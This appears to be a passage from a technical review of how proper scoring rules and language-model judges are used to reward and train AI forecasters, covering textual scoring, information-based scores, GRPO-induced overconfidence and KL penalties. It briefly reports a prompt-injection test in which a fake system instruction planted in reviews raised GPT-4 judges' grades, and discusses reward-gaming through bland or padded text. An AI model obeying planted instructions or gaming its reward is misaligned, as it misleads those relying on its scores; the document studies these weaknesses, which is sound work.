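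This version is proper only under what Wu and Hartline call *know-it-or-not* beliefs, where the writer either knows the truth about a point or knows only the prior. That suits homework, where a reviewer has either found the mistake or not. Forecasters are usually somewhere in between. Someone who gives the crossing a 30% chance of closing expects a score of 0.56 from writing that it will close, 0.50 from silence and 0.44 from writing that it will stay open. They do best by predicting a closure they think is unlikely, because the best answer depends only on whether their belief is above or below the prior.

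The payer can avoid this by reading probabilities from the text. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* gives the example of taking "likely correct" to mean 70%. The payer could then score each point with the Brier score, and the forecaster would want the model to read 30% for the crossing. This elicits the probability of each point but not how the points depend on each other, such as whether the forecaster expects the crossing to close only if the truce fails.

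The payer also has to choose the points without regard to what happened. Suppose the crossing has a 20% chance of closing, and the March summary would certainly mention a closure but would mention an open crossing only a quarter of the time. If the payer takes the points from that summary alone, the crossing will have closed in half the cases where its status is scored, so the best report is 50% rather than 20%. A list drawn up before March avoids this bias, but the summary may omit some of the points. Elicitation GPT counts an instructor's silence as a favourable opinion, which makes sense for mistakes in homework. Silence about a border crossing is harder to interpret, and the agency would have to check another source.

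### If the language model misreads the forecast

Wu and Hartline prove that their system is proper for know-it-or-not beliefs if the language model reads every text correctly. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* requires only that the model read any given report correctly on any given point more than half the time. If the model confused "will close" with "will stay open" in 60% of cases, someone certain that the crossing would stay open would expect a score of 0.475 for saying so and 0.525 for saying the opposite.

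Smaller errors matter when the model interprets words as probabilities. If it takes "likely" to mean 85%, a forecaster who means 70% has to find another phrase. The reward then encourages forecasters to express their honest beliefs in phrases the model will interpret correctly. An official may interpret those phrases differently.

However badly a model misreads a written forecast, a forecaster with no information can't expect to beat the prior by tricking it, provided that the trick doesn't depend on the outcome. The model only records the forecast's answers, and a proper rule then scores them. A deceptive text can therefore change only which answers are recorded, and no fixed set of answers has a higher expected score than the prior for this forecaster. This guarantee doesn't hold when a judge awards the score directly. When Wu and Hartline added a fake system instruction to each review,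 asking for a slightly higher score, GPT-4's average grade rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They tested the system, also built on GPT-4, on 628 reviews from three university courses. They ranked the students by average review score and compared that ranking with rankings based on the instructor's scores for the same reviews and on overall course grades. The table gives rank correlations for the most consistent of the four scoring formulas they tried, which counts only the two topics with the most points.

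| Comparison | Algorithms 1 | Algorithms 2 | Mechanism design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation GPT and instructor's scores | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 as direct judge and instructor's scores | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Elicitation GPT and course grades | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 as direct judge and course grades | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Instructor's scores and course grades | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

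The direct judge's scores agreed more closely with the instructor's in two of the three courses, but Elicitation GPT's scores tracked course grades better in all three, and better than the instructor's own scores did. These differences are uncertain because each course had only 12 to 24 students. Elicitation GPT's performance also depended heavily on the language model. With GPT-3.5, its correlation with the instructor's scores fell to 0.18 and 0.11 in the two algorithms courses, mainly because that model summarised the reviews badly.

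Many scoring rules are proper, and some agree with human graders better than others. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* searches for the proper rule with the smallest squared difference from a set of human scores, in this case an instructor's. It does this by choosing six values for each point, one for each combination of three possible reports and two possible truths. On 516 reviews from the two algorithms courses, the resulting rule's scores for individual reviews had a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's, compared with 0.29 for the average V-shaped rule. The mean squared error was 1.7, compared with 9.5 for the V-shaped rule and 3.7 for giving every review the same score.

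Some of that improvement may not strengthen the incentive to write a good review. A rule stays proper if the payer adds an amount that depends only on the truth, because the writer can't influence that amount. Adding it can still improve the match with the instructor, for example if the instructor tends to give lower marks to reviews of flawed homework. The fitted rules contain some points, mostly about clarity, where the payment depends on the truth and hardly at all on what the student wrote. Points about correctness carried stronger incentives. Each assignment had only about 23 reviews, so a payer should check a fitted rule on new reviews before relying on it.

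### Scoring what a reader would conclude

A payer can also score a long text by the probabilities that someone would draw from it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a language model this way. The model writes a paragraph $t$ on a topic. A reader then receives a question $x$ about the topic and uses the paragraph to give each possible answer a probability. If the reader gives the true answer $y$ the probability $f(x,t)_y$, the reward is

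$$\log f(x,t)_y .$$

This reward is the log score applied to the reader's forecast, so the best paragraph leads the reader to the writer's own probabilities, if such a paragraph exists. The reward therefore addresses the kind of honesty that matters to the official in the earlier example, who read "a real risk" as more likely than not.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. They first had it write many paragraphs on each topic. A larger model then merged these drafts into one paragraph, giving each claim a confidence that matched how often it appeared, such as about 90% for a claim found in 90% of the drafts. They fine-tuned the Llama model on the merged paragraphs, then trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward above and a KL penalty.

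Human readers would have been too slow for training, so two small models did the reading. One listed the answers that the paragraph offered, and the other gave each answer a probability. Nothing forced these probabilities to add up to 1, so a paragraph could have earned full marks by making every answer look certain. The researchers therefore subtracted

$$\lambda\,\Bigl|\,1-\sum_{y'} f(x,t)_{y'}\Bigr|,$$

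with $\lambda$ greater than 1. Multiplying all the probabilities by $c>1$ then gains $\log c$ but costs $\lambda(c-1)$, which is always more.

Human and simulated readers gave much better calibrated answers after reading the trained model's paragraphs than after reading those of a model trained only to be factually correct, and their answers were at least about as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions. The trained model's individual claims were also better calibrated in biographies of 500 people, a task it had not trained on. In the biographies, the model that had only learned from the merged paragraphs made a larger share of correct claims than the factual model, but Band and colleagues attribute this to its less precise claims.

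For the ceasefire, the agency could choose its questions in advance, keep them secret and have a reader model answer them from each forecast. The forecaster would then have to cover whatever the agency might ask. Human readers may still draw different conclusions from the same text than the model does. In the tests, these readers were told to ignore what they already knew, which an official with long experience of the conflict would not do.

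Later work has mostly separated the confidence from the prose. Damani and colleagues' reward, for example, scores one probability stated alongside a short answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes another method, DCPO, which trains the reasoning and the stated confidence separately because improving accuracy can conflict with improving calibration. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, from August 2026, calls for comparing training on proper scores with correcting a model's probabilities afterwards, using equal data and computing power for both.

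### Scoring the probability of the outcome text

A language model can be scored without any reader, because it already assigns a probability to every text. It does so one token at a time, so the log score for an outcome text $o$ with tokens $o_1,\dots,o_T$ is

$$\log p(o)=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\log p(o_k\mid o_1,\dots,o_{k-1}).$$

If the forecaster believes $q$ and reports $p$, the expected loss from misreporting is

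$$\sum_o q(o)\log q(o)-\sum_o q(o)\log p(o)=\sum_o q(o)\log\frac{q(o)}{p(o)}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $p=q$. The log score is therefore strictly proper for whole texts and doesn't need a judge or a list of outcomes.

It is also *local*, meaning the reward depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score isn't local when there are more than two options, because it also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability. Shao and colleagues cite a 1979 result by Bernardo that every proper local score has the form $A\log p(o)+B(o)$, where $A$ is a constant and $B(o)$ doesn't depend on the forecast.

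The reason is short. Suppose the payment is $g(p(o))$, and the forecaster moves a little probability from text 2 to text 1. The expected payment changes in proportion to

$$q_1\,g'(p_1)-q_2\,g'(p_2).$$

For honesty to be best, this must be zero when $p=q$, whatever the two probabilities are. So $q\,g'(q)$ must be the same for every $q$, which makes $g'(q)$ proportional to $1/q$ and $g$ a logarithm. The argument needs at least three possible outcomes, because with only two, the probability of one determines the probability of the other.

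Locality makes the score practical for long texts because the payer only has to compute the probability of the summary that appeared. Kernel scores use samples to avoid computing the probability of every possible summary.

Most of the score, however, depends on wording. If the summary makes clear which event $\omega$ happened, its log-probability splits into two parts:

$$\log p(o)=\log p(\omega)+\log p(o\mid\omega).$$

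Raising the probability of the right event from 50% to 90% adds 0.59 to the log score. In a summary of 400 tokens, predicting the wording better by 0.01 per token adds 4. A model that matches news agency style slightly better can therefore outscore one with much better forecasts of the conflict. The score is still proper, because better event probabilities improve it whatever the wording. But it is a poor way to compare forecasters, because it mixes style with meaning. The same problem complicated the log-probability results for simulated conversation.

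Longer texts also get lower scores. Dividing the score by the number of tokens to correct for this makes the score improper. The forecaster then maximises $\sum_o q(o)\log p(o)/T(o)$, where $T(o)$ is the length of text $o$, and the best report is proportional to $q(o)/T(o)$. If peace and war are equally likely, and a peaceful month produces a summary of 100 tokens while a war produces one of 400, the best report gives the peace summary an 80% chance.

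Shao and colleagues note that critics also object to the log score's unlimited penalty and its sensitivity to small changes. Giving the actual text a chance of one in a billion instead of one in a million lowers the score by a further 6.9 points, more than any realistic improvement in forecasting the truce would raise it.

Finally, someone has to supply the probabilities. A person can't assign a probability to every possible news summary, and some commercial models don't reveal theirs, so a payer who wants to score an ordinary written forecast needs another source of probabilities.

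### Measuring how much a forecast reveals

The payer can use its own language model for this. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, propose a score called GEM, which measures how much more probable the reference text becomes once the model has read the report:

$$\text{GEM}(t,o)=\log P(o\mid t)-\log P(o).$$

If the March summary becomes 100 times more probable after the model reads the forecast, the score is about 4.6. The average score over many tasks estimates the *mutual information* between reports and references, which measures how much we can learn about one from the other.

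The subtracted term removes credit for anything the model would have predicted without the forecast. But it is the same for every forecast of a given event, so it doesn't affect which forecast scores highest. Xu and colleagues point out in the GEM paper that the incentive can come from the first term alone. That term is a log score on the probabilities that a language model derives from the forecast. GEM therefore resembles the reward for linguistic calibration, with the news summary in place of the answer.

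GEM therefore treats stated odds differently than a similarity judge does. An example is the forecaster who gives peace and war a 45% chance each and sporadic fighting 10%, with one outcome text for each result. The probabilities in the middle column are invented.

| Forecast | Model's probabilities after reading it (peace, war, sporadic fighting) | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| "The ceasefire will hold" | 90%, 5%, 5% | −1.70 |
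| "There will be sporadic fighting" | 15%, 15%, 70% | −1.74 |
| The odds, which the model takes literally | 45%, 45%, 10% | −0.95 |
| The odds, which the model takes loosely | 50%, 35%, 15% | −0.97 |

Stating the odds earns the most, even if the model's predictions reflect them imprecisely. But this works only if the model's predictions of a long news summary respond to a phrase such as "a 45% chance". A payer could test this by changing the numbers in a forecast and checking whether the probabilities of the possible summaries change to match. The guarantee in the GEM paper similarly requires the model's predictions to be close to the true distribution, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

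A report can also make the reference more predictable just by sharing its style or topic. To limit this, the researchers have a language model rewrite both texts in a standard style. A variant, GEM-S, also includes a synopsis of the task in both terms, so that a report earns credit only for what it adds to the synopsis. They tested this on reviews of 300 machine learning papers by replacing each human review with one a language model wrote from the abstract alone. The average GEM score fell by 0.19 standard deviations and the average GEM-S score by 0.57, while GPT-4o, used as an ordinary judge, scored the replacements 0.72 standard deviations higher than the originals. For a forecast, the synopsis could be the question and the background everyone already has.

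Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, propose a score called TVD-MI that doesn't use word probabilities. A language model judges whether two texts come from the same source, and the score is the share of "yes" answers for matching pairs minus the share for unrelated pairs. If the model links a vague report to its own reference 60% of the time and to an unrelated one 55% of the time, the report earns only 0.05. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains why a yes-or-no answer is enough. The score estimates a measure called total variation, and for that purpose the best possible judge only has to decide whether a pair is more likely to be matching than unrelated, not how much more likely.

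Robertson and Koyejo tested whether the score could distinguish pairs of faithful texts from pairs in which one text was manipulative or careless. It ranked the faithful pair higher 70% to 77% of the time in nine kinds of translation and summarisation, but only 54% of the time for peer reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary judge that was also given a reference did so 65% to 74% of the time for translation and summarisation, and 48% of the time for peer reviews.

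Xu and colleagues compared such scores and introduced a statement-level version. A language model splits the true reference and an unrelated one into separate claims, then checks whether the report supports each claim. The report gains points for supporting the true reference's claims and loses points for supporting the unrelated one's, so generic content roughly cancels out. None of the rewrites that had fooled ordinary judges fooled this version or TVD-MI. But the statement-level score's correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.20 to 0.47 on four datasets, below those of the best ordinary judge on each.

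### What the information guarantee covers

The theoretical case for these scores rests on the *data-processing inequality*. Let $X$ be the original report, $Y$ the reference and $\sigma(X)$ any rewrite made without further knowledge of $Y$. Then

$$I(\sigma(X);Y)\le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information. Rewriting a report can lose information about the reference, but it can't create any.

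Real scores only estimate mutual information. Suppose the average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value for the original reports and for every kind of rewrite under consideration. Writing $\bar S$ for the average score, we get

$$\bar S(\sigma(X))\le I(\sigma(X);Y)+\varepsilon\le I(X;Y)+\varepsilon\le \bar S(X)+2\varepsilon .$$

Therefore, if the estimate's error is at most $\varepsilon$, no rewrite can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ on average. For example, an error of at most 0.05 limits the average gain to 0.10. Xu and colleagues stress that this limit on the error is a strong condition, because the estimate has to be accurate even on strange texts written to exploit its errors.

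The inequality also allows lies to score as well as the truth. Suppose half of all ceasefires hold, and a forecaster predicts 80% of the outcomes correctly. The mutual information between the forecasts and the outcomes is about 0.19. It stays the same if the forecaster always writes the opposite of what they believe, because anyone who knows the pattern can reverse it. Under the inequality, rewriting can at most preserve information, and this rewriting preserves all of it. Robertson and Koyejo state that truthful reporting can be the unique best strategy under some measures of this kind, but a one-to-one relabelling like this one is a counterexample.

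In practice, a language model would probably not match "war will resume" to a summary of a peaceful month, so the liar would score badly. But this protection comes from the model interpreting ordinary language correctly, so mutual-information scores depend on that just as Elicitation GPT does.

Adding text can also raise a forecaster's score in cases where rewriting can't. For example, a forecaster might fill a report with names of towns and mediators that are likely to appear in the summary whatever happens. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover agents who add as much source-specific detail as possible, and they did not test such agents.

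### Choosing the unrelated text

The comparison text matters even more in forecasting. Let $T(t,o)$ be 1 if the model says that forecast $t$ matches text $o$ and 0 otherwise, and let $m(o)$ be the probability that the payer picks $o$ as the comparison. The expected TVD-MI score is then

$$\sum_o\bigl(q(o)-m(o)\bigr)\,T(t,o).$$

This score is a similarity reward minus a penalty for matching comparison texts, which usually come from a different task. For a ceasefire forecast, the comparison text might be a summary of a foreign election, which no ceasefire forecast would match. The penalty is then zero, so a forecaster can earn the full reward by restating the topic.

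The table compares this with a payer who picks each of the three possible ceasefire summaries equally often as the comparison. The forecaster has the same belief as before.

| Forecast | Chance of matching the real outcome | Score with an election summary as comparison | Score with a possible ceasefire outcome as comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ceasefire holds | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Sporadic fighting | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.23 |
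| Either the ceasefire holds or full war resumes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| There will be news about the ceasefire | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Comparing a forecast with other outcomes of the same question removes the reward for saying nothing. The best answer becomes "either the ceasefire holds or full war resumes", which is sincere and more useful than "sporadic fighting". The change also helps with the graded similarities from the first ceasefire example, where peace and war score 0 and sporadic fighting scores −0.09 once the payer subtracts each text's average similarity to the three outcomes.

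The forecast still doesn't reveal the forecaster's probabilities. With a yes-or-no judge, the best text matches exactly the outcomes the forecaster considers more likely than the comparison frequencies imply. Someone who gives peace 60%, war 35% and sporadic fighting 5% would write the same sentence as someone who gives them 45%, 45% and 10%. The V-shaped rule has the same limitation, with the prior in place of the comparison frequencies.

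The payer also needs realistic comparison texts. If a journalist writes the real summary and a language model writes the alternatives, the judge may pick out the real one by its style, and forecasters could earn points by writing like a journalist. One author could avoid this by writing all the possible summaries before the event, but the payer would then again have a fixed list of outcomes, and could ask for probabilities and apply the Brier score instead.

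GEM doesn't need alternative outcomes, because its log score favours accurate odds. If both its terms include the question, restating the topic should add little to the score. It therefore seems the most promising of the mutual-information scores for forecasts. However, its tests so far have involved reviews, summaries and answers whose writers had access to the source or the question.

### When there is no outcome to compare with

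Some forecasts, such as whether a settlement will last 20 years, resolve too late to base payment on the outcome. *Peer prediction* instead pays people according to how well their reports predict someone else's. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, extended it from ratings and multiple-choice answers to text. In their method, a language model reads one person's review and predicts another's review of the same item. The first reviewer earns more when the prediction is better.

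If the model predicts well enough, careful and truthful reviewing is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer can gain much by doing otherwise if all the others are careful and truthful. In tests on reviews of machine learning papers, replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score, and using GPT-3.5 instead lowered it further. A version that rewards only what a review adds to the paper's abstract penalised both replacements more heavily.

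When applied to forecasts, this method rewards people for revealing information that helps predict other forecasters' opinions, even if that information has little to do with the event. If all the forecasters rely on the same news agency, they can agree closely and all be wrong. The problem is worse if they use the same language model. The GEM paper warns that if every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, GPT-4o might get the highest mutual-information score.

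## Does a proper reward make a trained model honest?

A paid forecaster can work out which answer has the highest expected reward and submit it immediately. Training moves a model towards that answer gradually, and often ends before the model reaches it. Both the harm from an improper reward and the benefit from a proper one may therefore be smaller than the theory suggests.

### How far a similarity reward bends a model

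Suppose a model starts out honest in the ceasefire example. It predicts peace in 45% of its answers, war in 45% and sporadic fighting in 10%, which are also the probabilities it assigns to them. The similarity reward pays 0.60 on average for peace or war and 0.64 for sporadic fighting. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, training maximises

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,u(x)-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)},$$

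where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the honest starting model. The formula given earlier for the best policy is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{u(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the first expression gives

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi^*(x)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is smallest at $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Sporadic fighting has a reward 0.04 higher than each alternative, so training multiplies its odds against each of them by $e^{0.04/\beta}$.

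| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of "sporadic fighting" | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 10% | 0.604 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 14% | 0.606 |
| 0.02 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.618 |
| 0.01 | 55 | 86% | 0.634 |
| 0.005 | 3,000 | 99.7% | 0.640 |

At a strength of 0.1, a developer would hardly notice the change. Even someone who knew the model's true belief would need nearly 300 sampled forecasts before a share of 14% was two standard errors above 10%. The average reward wouldn't reveal the change either, since it rises by only 0.002. At a strength of 0.02, the model predicts sporadic fighting more often than peace or war. Developers often use penalties weaker than 0.02. For example, *AlphaBet* used a strength of 0.005 when it reproduced the OpenForecaster training method.

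Stopping training early has much the same effect as a penalty. In an idealised form of training, each step multiplies a text's probability by $e^{\eta u(x)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After $k$ steps, the policy is exactly the one in the table for $\beta=1/(k\eta)$. With a step size of 0.1, 100 steps produce the 14% policy ($\beta=0.1$) and 500 steps produce the 45% policy ($\beta=0.02$).

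A model trained on similarity may therefore look honest only because it was trained briefly or with a strong penalty. If its developer then trains it for longer to improve its forecasts, it will shift to giving the bland answer.

With a proper reward, the penalty is harmful because it also limits how far training corrects the model's forecasts. Suppose a model's evidence supports 70%, but before training its stated probabilities are normally distributed around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Under a Brier reward with penalty weight $\beta=0.02$, the best policy states 60% on average, halfway between the model's original average and the probability its evidence supports. With $\beta=0.001$, it states 69%. A stronger penalty therefore keeps the model closer to its earlier forecasts, whether or not those were honest.

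### Five proper rules used as rewards

Strictly proper rules all have the same best report, but they differ in how much they charge for missing it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, from August 2026, tests whether that matters in training. For a smooth rule on a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who believes $q$ and reports $p$ expects to lose

$$\int_q^p (x-q)\,w(x)\,dx,$$

where the weight $w(x)$ says how much errors near the probability $x$ count. The loss is zero at $p=q$ whatever the weight. A constant weight gives the Brier score, while the log score has the weight $1/(x(1-x))$, which grows without limit towards 0 and 1.

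The experiment also included the spherical score and two rules from the *beta family*, which weight errors at different probabilities according to a beta distribution. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those around 50%. Under Beta(8,8), an error near 50% counts about 1,300 times as much as an equally large error near 10%.

The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-OSS-120B with each rule for 200 steps on 7,076 questions about news events. They then tested the five models on 965 other questions, with five forecasts per question.

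| Training reward | Log score (higher is better) | Brier penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 |
| No training | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

All five rewards lowered the Brier penalty significantly. For comparison, always forecasting 28.5%, the test set's overall frequency of yes answers, would have given a penalty of 0.204. Beta(8,8) did worst on every measure in the table, which makes sense if most of the events were unlikely and the rule barely penalized errors on them.

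The models also differed in ways that these scores don't show. The model trained on Beta(8,8) wrote answers about seven times as long as those of the model trained on the spherical score. The researchers split each model's improvement into three estimated parts: less systematic bias, more information about the outcome, and less random variation. The Brier-trained model gained most from information, and the log-trained model had the least random variation. This difference persisted when they repeated both runs with three random seeds, but the small gaps in overall scores did not reliably persist. They trained only one model on each of the other three rules, and they used the same settings for all five rules, which may have suited some better than others.

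An agency that acts on a single forecast might prefer the steadier log-trained model, while one that averages many forecasts can tolerate more random variation. Properness doesn't help with this choice because it concerns only the report that would be best after unlimited training.

### How GRPO can spoil a proper reward

GRPO can make a model overconfident even when the reward is proper, because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

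Suppose the true chance of a yes is 70%, and half of a group's forecasts are 65% and the other half are 75%. The two forecasts are equally far from the truth, so a proper reward should favour neither. The table shows how much more reward the 75% forecast gets than the 65% one.

| | If the answer is yes (70%) | If the answer is no (30%) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | +0.06 | −0.14 | 0 |
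| Brier reward after the division | +2 | −2 | +0.8 |

Before the division, the higher forecast usually scores slightly better and sometimes scores much worse, so the gains and losses balance on average. The division makes every gain and loss the same size. Since the higher forecast scores better 70% of the time, training pushes the probability up.

The push does not stop at 75%. When a large group's forecasts cluster around $p$ and the true chance is $q$, the division moves the best report to a new probability $\tilde q$ with odds

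$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This holds for every smooth proper score on a yes-or-no question. The reward after a yes changes with $p$ in proportion to $(1-p)w(p)$, and the reward after a no in proportion to $p\,w(p)$, so the weight $w(p)$ cancels. If the forecasts start at an honest 70%, the target is 84%. When they reach 84%, the target becomes 93%, then 97%, and so on towards certainty.

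Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, identified this mechanism and tested it with a log score as the reward. They first invented 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, with a set chance of a yes for each category. A minimal model chose a probability between 1% and 99% for each category. With ordinary GRPO, it learned to answer 1% for every category whose true chance was below half and 99% for every category above half. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

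They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on results from gene-editing experiments to give the probability that suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a set of other genes. The calibration error was 0.292 when training divided by the group's spread and 0.036 when it did not. Two other reinforcement learning methods that do not use this division were also well calibrated, with errors of 0.038 and 0.040. All four models were right in 67% or 68% of cases, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem. A KL penalty of 0.001 did not prevent the miscalibration.

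*AlphaBet* extends the analysis to questions with several options. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards when option $k$ happens, the division replaces the belief $q$ with

$$\tilde q(k)\;\propto\;\frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result describes the immediate push on a large group that has read the same evidence. With more than two options, the push can flatten a forecast or move probability sideways, as well as sharpen it. When the researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, under both Brier and log rewards, the division made the forecasts steadily more overconfident. Accuracy stayed about the same.

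The same formula shows that the division makes a similarity reward worse. In the ceasefire example, an honest policy's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.38 when peace or war happens and 0.12 when sporadic fighting does. Training therefore gives months of sporadic fighting about three times the weight of other months, as if the model's probability for them were 26% instead of 10%. This increases the bland answer's advantage over peace from 0.04 to 0.10.

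The division also weakens the KL penalty meant to limit such drift, because GRPO usually divides the rewards but not the penalty. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that this makes the penalty's effective strength proportional to the spread of the rewards. It also finds a related effect in models trained to agree with their own majority answer, where a bonus for rare answers must be two to three times larger if developers add it after the division. In the ceasefire example, a penalty of 0.1 held the bland answer to 14% without the division, but the same calculation for large groups gives 45% with it.

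Leaving out the division takes no extra memory or computing time, and forecasting researchers now commonly do so. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) were among the first, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their 14-billion-parameter model was at least as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1 and considerably better calibrated.

### Learning from a single outcome

Each event happens only once, so even an undistorted proper reward is noisy. Suppose the true chance of a yes is 70% and training compares forecasts of 70% and 60%. Under the Brier score, the 70% forecast scores 0.07 better than the 60% forecast if the answer is yes and 0.13 worse if it is no. Its average advantage is 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.09. It takes about 84 such questions for the average advantage to equal one standard error, and training reinforces the worse forecast on about 30% of them.

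Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, ran into this problem with American football. Their model estimates the probability that the team with the ball will win, given the state of the game at a particular play. When they trained it using the Brier score against the game's actual result as the reward, calibration got worse. They say the single result pulled the model towards whatever happened to occur, and training on the final probability also made its reasoning incoherent.

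They replaced the result with an empirical win rate, the share of past teams in a similar situation that went on to win. If that rate is $r$, the reward for a forecast $p$ is $-(p-r)^2$. When $r$ is 70%, a forecast of 70% always scores 0.01 higher than one of 60%. They also avoided training the reasoning directly, either by having the model answer without reasoning first or by training only on the part of the answer that contains the forecast. Trained this way, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly was as well calibrated as the betting market. It was also better calibrated than a frontier model with no special training, although the two had the same Brier score.

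The new reward gives the model an incentive to report its expectation of the historical win rate, which can differ from its belief about the game. Suppose the quarterback has just been injured and the historical rate doesn't account for injuries. A forecaster who thinks the team's chance has fallen from 70% to 50% still gets the highest reward by reporting 70%. The betting market still slightly outperformed the model, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information of this kind.

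Football also has thousands of comparable situations. A win rate based on 100 of them has a standard error of about 5 percentage points when the true rate is 70%. An aid agency is unlikely to find 100 ceasefires that resemble the one it is asking about.

Market prices are another substitute for outcomes. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, first tested the effect of noise with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy treated each answer as the percentage chance of a 100, and replaced it with a random draw of either 100 or 0. In one run, a small model trained on these draws learned almost as well as one trained on the true answers. In another run, with different draws, it did little better than a model rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly.

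Levy then used prices from the 512 busiest markets on the exchange Polymarket as the targets. A 1.5-billion-parameter model came closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But both the training and this measure reward agreement with the market, so a model with better information than the market would score worse if it used that information.

Training on real outcomes can also work. The five-rule experiment used them, and Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, improved the forecasts of a 32-billion-parameter model by applying proper scores to resolved news events. A post on the forum LessWrong, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, describes the opposite switch to Levy's, from market prices to real outcomes. Its author began with market prices because training on them was more stable, then built a better research environment for the model, with time-restricted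 search trends and financial data. Training on real outcomes then became practical and produced a much larger improvement, though the reported test has only 100 questions. More data and better evidence therefore seem able to overcome the noise, at least for questions about the news.

### Adding other terms to a proper reward

Developers rarely use a scoring rule on its own, because they also need answers that a program can read. AlphaBet adds a format reward that is zero for a valid answer and negative otherwise. The penalty is up to 1 point for a badly formed answer and up to 0.5 for calls to tools that don't exist.

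The paper proves that this leaves the best achievable forecasting score unchanged, provided that some optimal forecaster passes every format check. The argument takes one line. Write $F(\pi)$ for a policy's expected forecasting score, $T(\pi)$ for the total including the format reward, and $\pi^\star$ for the optimal forecaster that passes every check. Then

$$T(\pi)\le F(\pi)\le F(\pi^\star)=T(\pi^\star).$$

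The first step holds because the format reward is never positive, and the last because $\pi^\star$ incurs no format penalty. So no policy can have a higher total reward than $\pi^\star$, and any policy with the same total must forecast equally well.

The condition is easy to meet when the checks require valid numbers that add up to about 1. ClaimDiff-RL's penalty on ambiguous phrases doesn't meet it, because a forecaster who is unsure whether to expect peace or war might be penalized for saying so. A developer can test any extra term the same way, by asking whether it could ever penalize an honest forecast.

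Small changes to the score can also break properness. To avoid infinite penalties, programmers often treat any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when computing the log score. AlphaBet's appendix shows that someone who gives war a 0.05% chance can then expect a slightly higher score by reporting 0%. The gain is only about 0.0005, so it hardly matters for most questions, but it might matter for a catastrophe whose probability is that low.

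A proper reward also doesn't guarantee that the model looked for all the relevant evidence. AlphaBet divides a forecaster's shortfall into an *information gap*, between what the available news supports and what the retrieved articles support, and a *reporting gap*, between what those articles support and the stated probabilities. A model that reads one article and reports exactly what that article supports has no reporting gap but may still have a large information gap.

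The researchers measured both kinds of improvement by swapping the articles that the trained and untrained models had found. When both models read the same articles, the trained model's Brier penalty was about 0.06 lower. When the same model read both sets of articles, its penalty was only 0.011 to 0.016 lower with the trained model's set. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, although searching got a little better too.

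### What counts as a model's belief?

Elicitation theory takes the forecaster's belief as given and is concerned with which report earns the highest expected reward. A person already has a belief before anyone offers a reward. Training a model changes both its report and the internal processes that produce it, so it isn't obvious what the report should match.

How often a model gives an answer is one possible measure of its belief, but it depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, from July 2026, reports that when the temperature rose from 0.2 to about 1.6 for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast, the share of samples that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%. The model's stated confidence stayed near 50%, and its accuracy stayed near 37%. The kernel score's penalty for self-similarity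 can make sampling frequencies match the outcomes, but only at the temperature used in training.

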